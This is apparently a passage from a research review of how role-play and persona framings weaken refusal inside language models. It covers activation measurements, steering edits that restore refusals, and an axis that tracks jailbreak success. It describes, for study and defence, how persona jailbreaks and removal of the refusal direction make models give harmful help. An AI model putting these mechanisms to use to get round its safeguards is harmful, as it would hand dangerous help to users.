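A score of 1 means the framing leaves the signal at full strength in its usual direction, and a score near 0 means little of it remains in that direction. When role play overturned a refusal, the score fell from at least 0.75 at the request to between 0.09 and 0.14 at the start of the answer. The score at the start of the answer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30, when the refusal survived. Most of the usual signal was missing even then, so a refusal doesn't seem to need all of it.

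A missing system message can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared in Gemma 2 9B, which never had one. Gemma's scores for overturned refusals were 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li then edited the activations just before the answer began. With the most effective settings, adding back what role play had removed raised refusals to 100%. That figure may be too high because they calculated and tested the edit on the same requests. In a more careful experiment with new requests, the researchers calculated the average internal change that each part of the role-play framing caused, then reversed that change. The table shows the resulting change in harmful help, in percentage points.

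| Internal change reversed | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the scenario to the instructions | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Adding the instructions to the scenario | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Adding the persona to both | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

Reversing the change from the instructions also did little once the prompt included a persona, so the last row doesn't show that personas hardly matter. Harmful help fell by 10.4 points in Gemma and changed by less than 5 in the other three models. Reversing the change from the scenario in the full framing still cut harmful help by 68.1 points in Gemma, but by only 14.1 in Llama and 10.1 in Qwen2.5, and it made almost no difference in Qwen3. How much a single edit can undo the full framing therefore depends heavily on the model.

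These edits also made models refuse harmless requests. Reversing the scenario's effect raised such refusals by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Strengthening refusal near the start of the answer can therefore restore refusals but make the model less useful. Moving the model towards the assistant instead adds few refusals and produces more harmless answers.

The loss comes after the model has detected the harm, but the fading harm signal doesn't show whether the character or the instructions cause the loss, because nobody measured how far these framings moved the models from the assistant. Zhong and Li reached a similar conclusion about compliance. In Llama, adding the refusal direction early in the network left refusals at 2.6%, while adding it later restored them to between 42.8% and 65.5%. This is weaker evidence about where in the network this happens, since their compliance push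 also acted late and could have overridden anything added before it.

### What does refusal depend on?

Different origins could explain why the refusal direction is nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis. The main direction in Gemma's persona space seems largely to predate post-training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similarity of only 0.155 between the refusal direction in another model, OLMo-3 7B, and its nearest counterpart before post-training. Directions for moral content, by contrast, had nearly settled by the end of pre-training, and post-training rotated them once by about 40 degrees.

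These results come from different models and measures, but they suggest that a model learns about characters and morality mainly from pre-training text, while post-training builds most of its refusal mechanism. If so, refusal could depend on the Assistant persona without being part of the direction that represents that persona.

Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo-3's activations between 42 matched pairs of requests and found that refusals depended mainly on a single signal for harm, while moral judgments drew on a wide range of moral content. Removing the refusal direction ended refusals on the test but barely changed the model's moral judgment. A model can therefore stop refusing without becoming evil, which fits the earlier results for flattering and confidently inaccurate characters.

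This may not hold for other models. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal seemed to depend on broader moral content, so a character's values might affect refusal more directly. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that reasons before answering, the reasoning could turn a refusal into compliance or the reverse. Neither result has the same causal support as the one from the OLMo-3 experiment.

Refusal may also have several parts. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found two directions in Gemma 2 9B, one for refusals of harmful requests and another for "self-reference" refusals. Removing either direction mainly reduced the corresponding kind of refusal. The standard refusal direction overlapped with both (cosine similarities of 0.68 and 0.24, respectively). A persona could weaken one kind of refusal and leave the other mostly intact, so an average over all refusals might hide the effect.

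### An axis that tracks jailbreak success

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* looked for an internal measure that could explain why everyday personas change how often the same attack succeeds. Park and colleagues recorded Llama 2 13B's activations just before it answered each of 50 harmful requests, once without a persona and once with each of five personality descriptions. They then trained a simple classifier to find the direction in those activations that best separated successful attacks from failed ones, and called this direction a refusal-related axis.

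Each persona's average projection onto this axis had a correlation of 0.94 with its attack success rate. The correlation fell to 0.61 for 15 everyday roles that were not used to train the axis.

The first figure is less surprising than it sounds because the classifier learned from the outcomes of these same attacks. An axis that separates individual successes from failures will usually also give higher averages to the personas with more successes. The 0.94 also comes from only six points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.99.

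The test on new roles is more informative. A correlation of 0.61 means the axis explains about 37% of the variation in success, compared with 15% to 27% for distance from the assistant in the 275-role experiment. But the interval around the correlation is again wide, at about 0.14 to 0.86, and the studies used different models, roles and attacks, so these figures can't show that a refusal-related axis predicts harm better than distance does.

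Park and colleagues found this pattern in one model under one attack, and they don't claim that the axis causes jailbreaks to succeed. They also didn't compare it with the Assistant Axis. If the two axes were nearly at right angles, as refusal and the Assistant Axis are in Zhong and Li's models, everyday roles might change jailbreak success without moving the model far from the assistant. That would help explain why a role like data analyst or philosophy tutor can make a model so vulnerable.

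### Distance, compliance or both?

The evidence best fits the view that distance from the assistant and a tendency to comply are partly separate influences on harmful answers. Distance alone can't explain why so many harmful answers remain after capping, or why pushing a model towards compliance removes refusals without moving it away from the assistant. But moving a model along the Assistant Axis halves harmful answers, which is hard to explain by compliance alone if the axis and the compliance direction are as unrelated in the larger models as they are in the smaller ones.

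A model's position on the axis and its compliance probably affect answers in different ways. Position seems to influence which character interprets the request, and so whether the model discusses shell companies or supplier contracts. Compliance seems to influence whether the model acts on the harm it has detected. The evidence for the effect of position is stronger, because two research teams made real persona jailbreaks succeed less often by moving models along the axis. The evidence on compliance comes from an artificial state in two small models, one of which mostly produced degenerate text.

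It remains unclear whether distance also weakens refusal itself. Researchers could test this by having one model play many characters and measuring its projection on the Assistant Axis, its projection on the compliance direction and the strength of its harm signal just before each harmful answer or refusal. If distance works by weakening the harm signal, it should predict little about refusals once researchers control for that signal.

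Researchers could then combine the two interventions on the same persona jailbreaks. Suppose 80% of answers are harmful without either intervention, and capping the axis and removing the compliance component each cut this to 40%. Using both should leave about 20% if they work independently, but about 40% if they correct the same problem. The researchers should also try capping on attacks that use no character. If it worked equally well there, the Assistant Axis would look more like a general control on safety than a measure of which character the model is playing.
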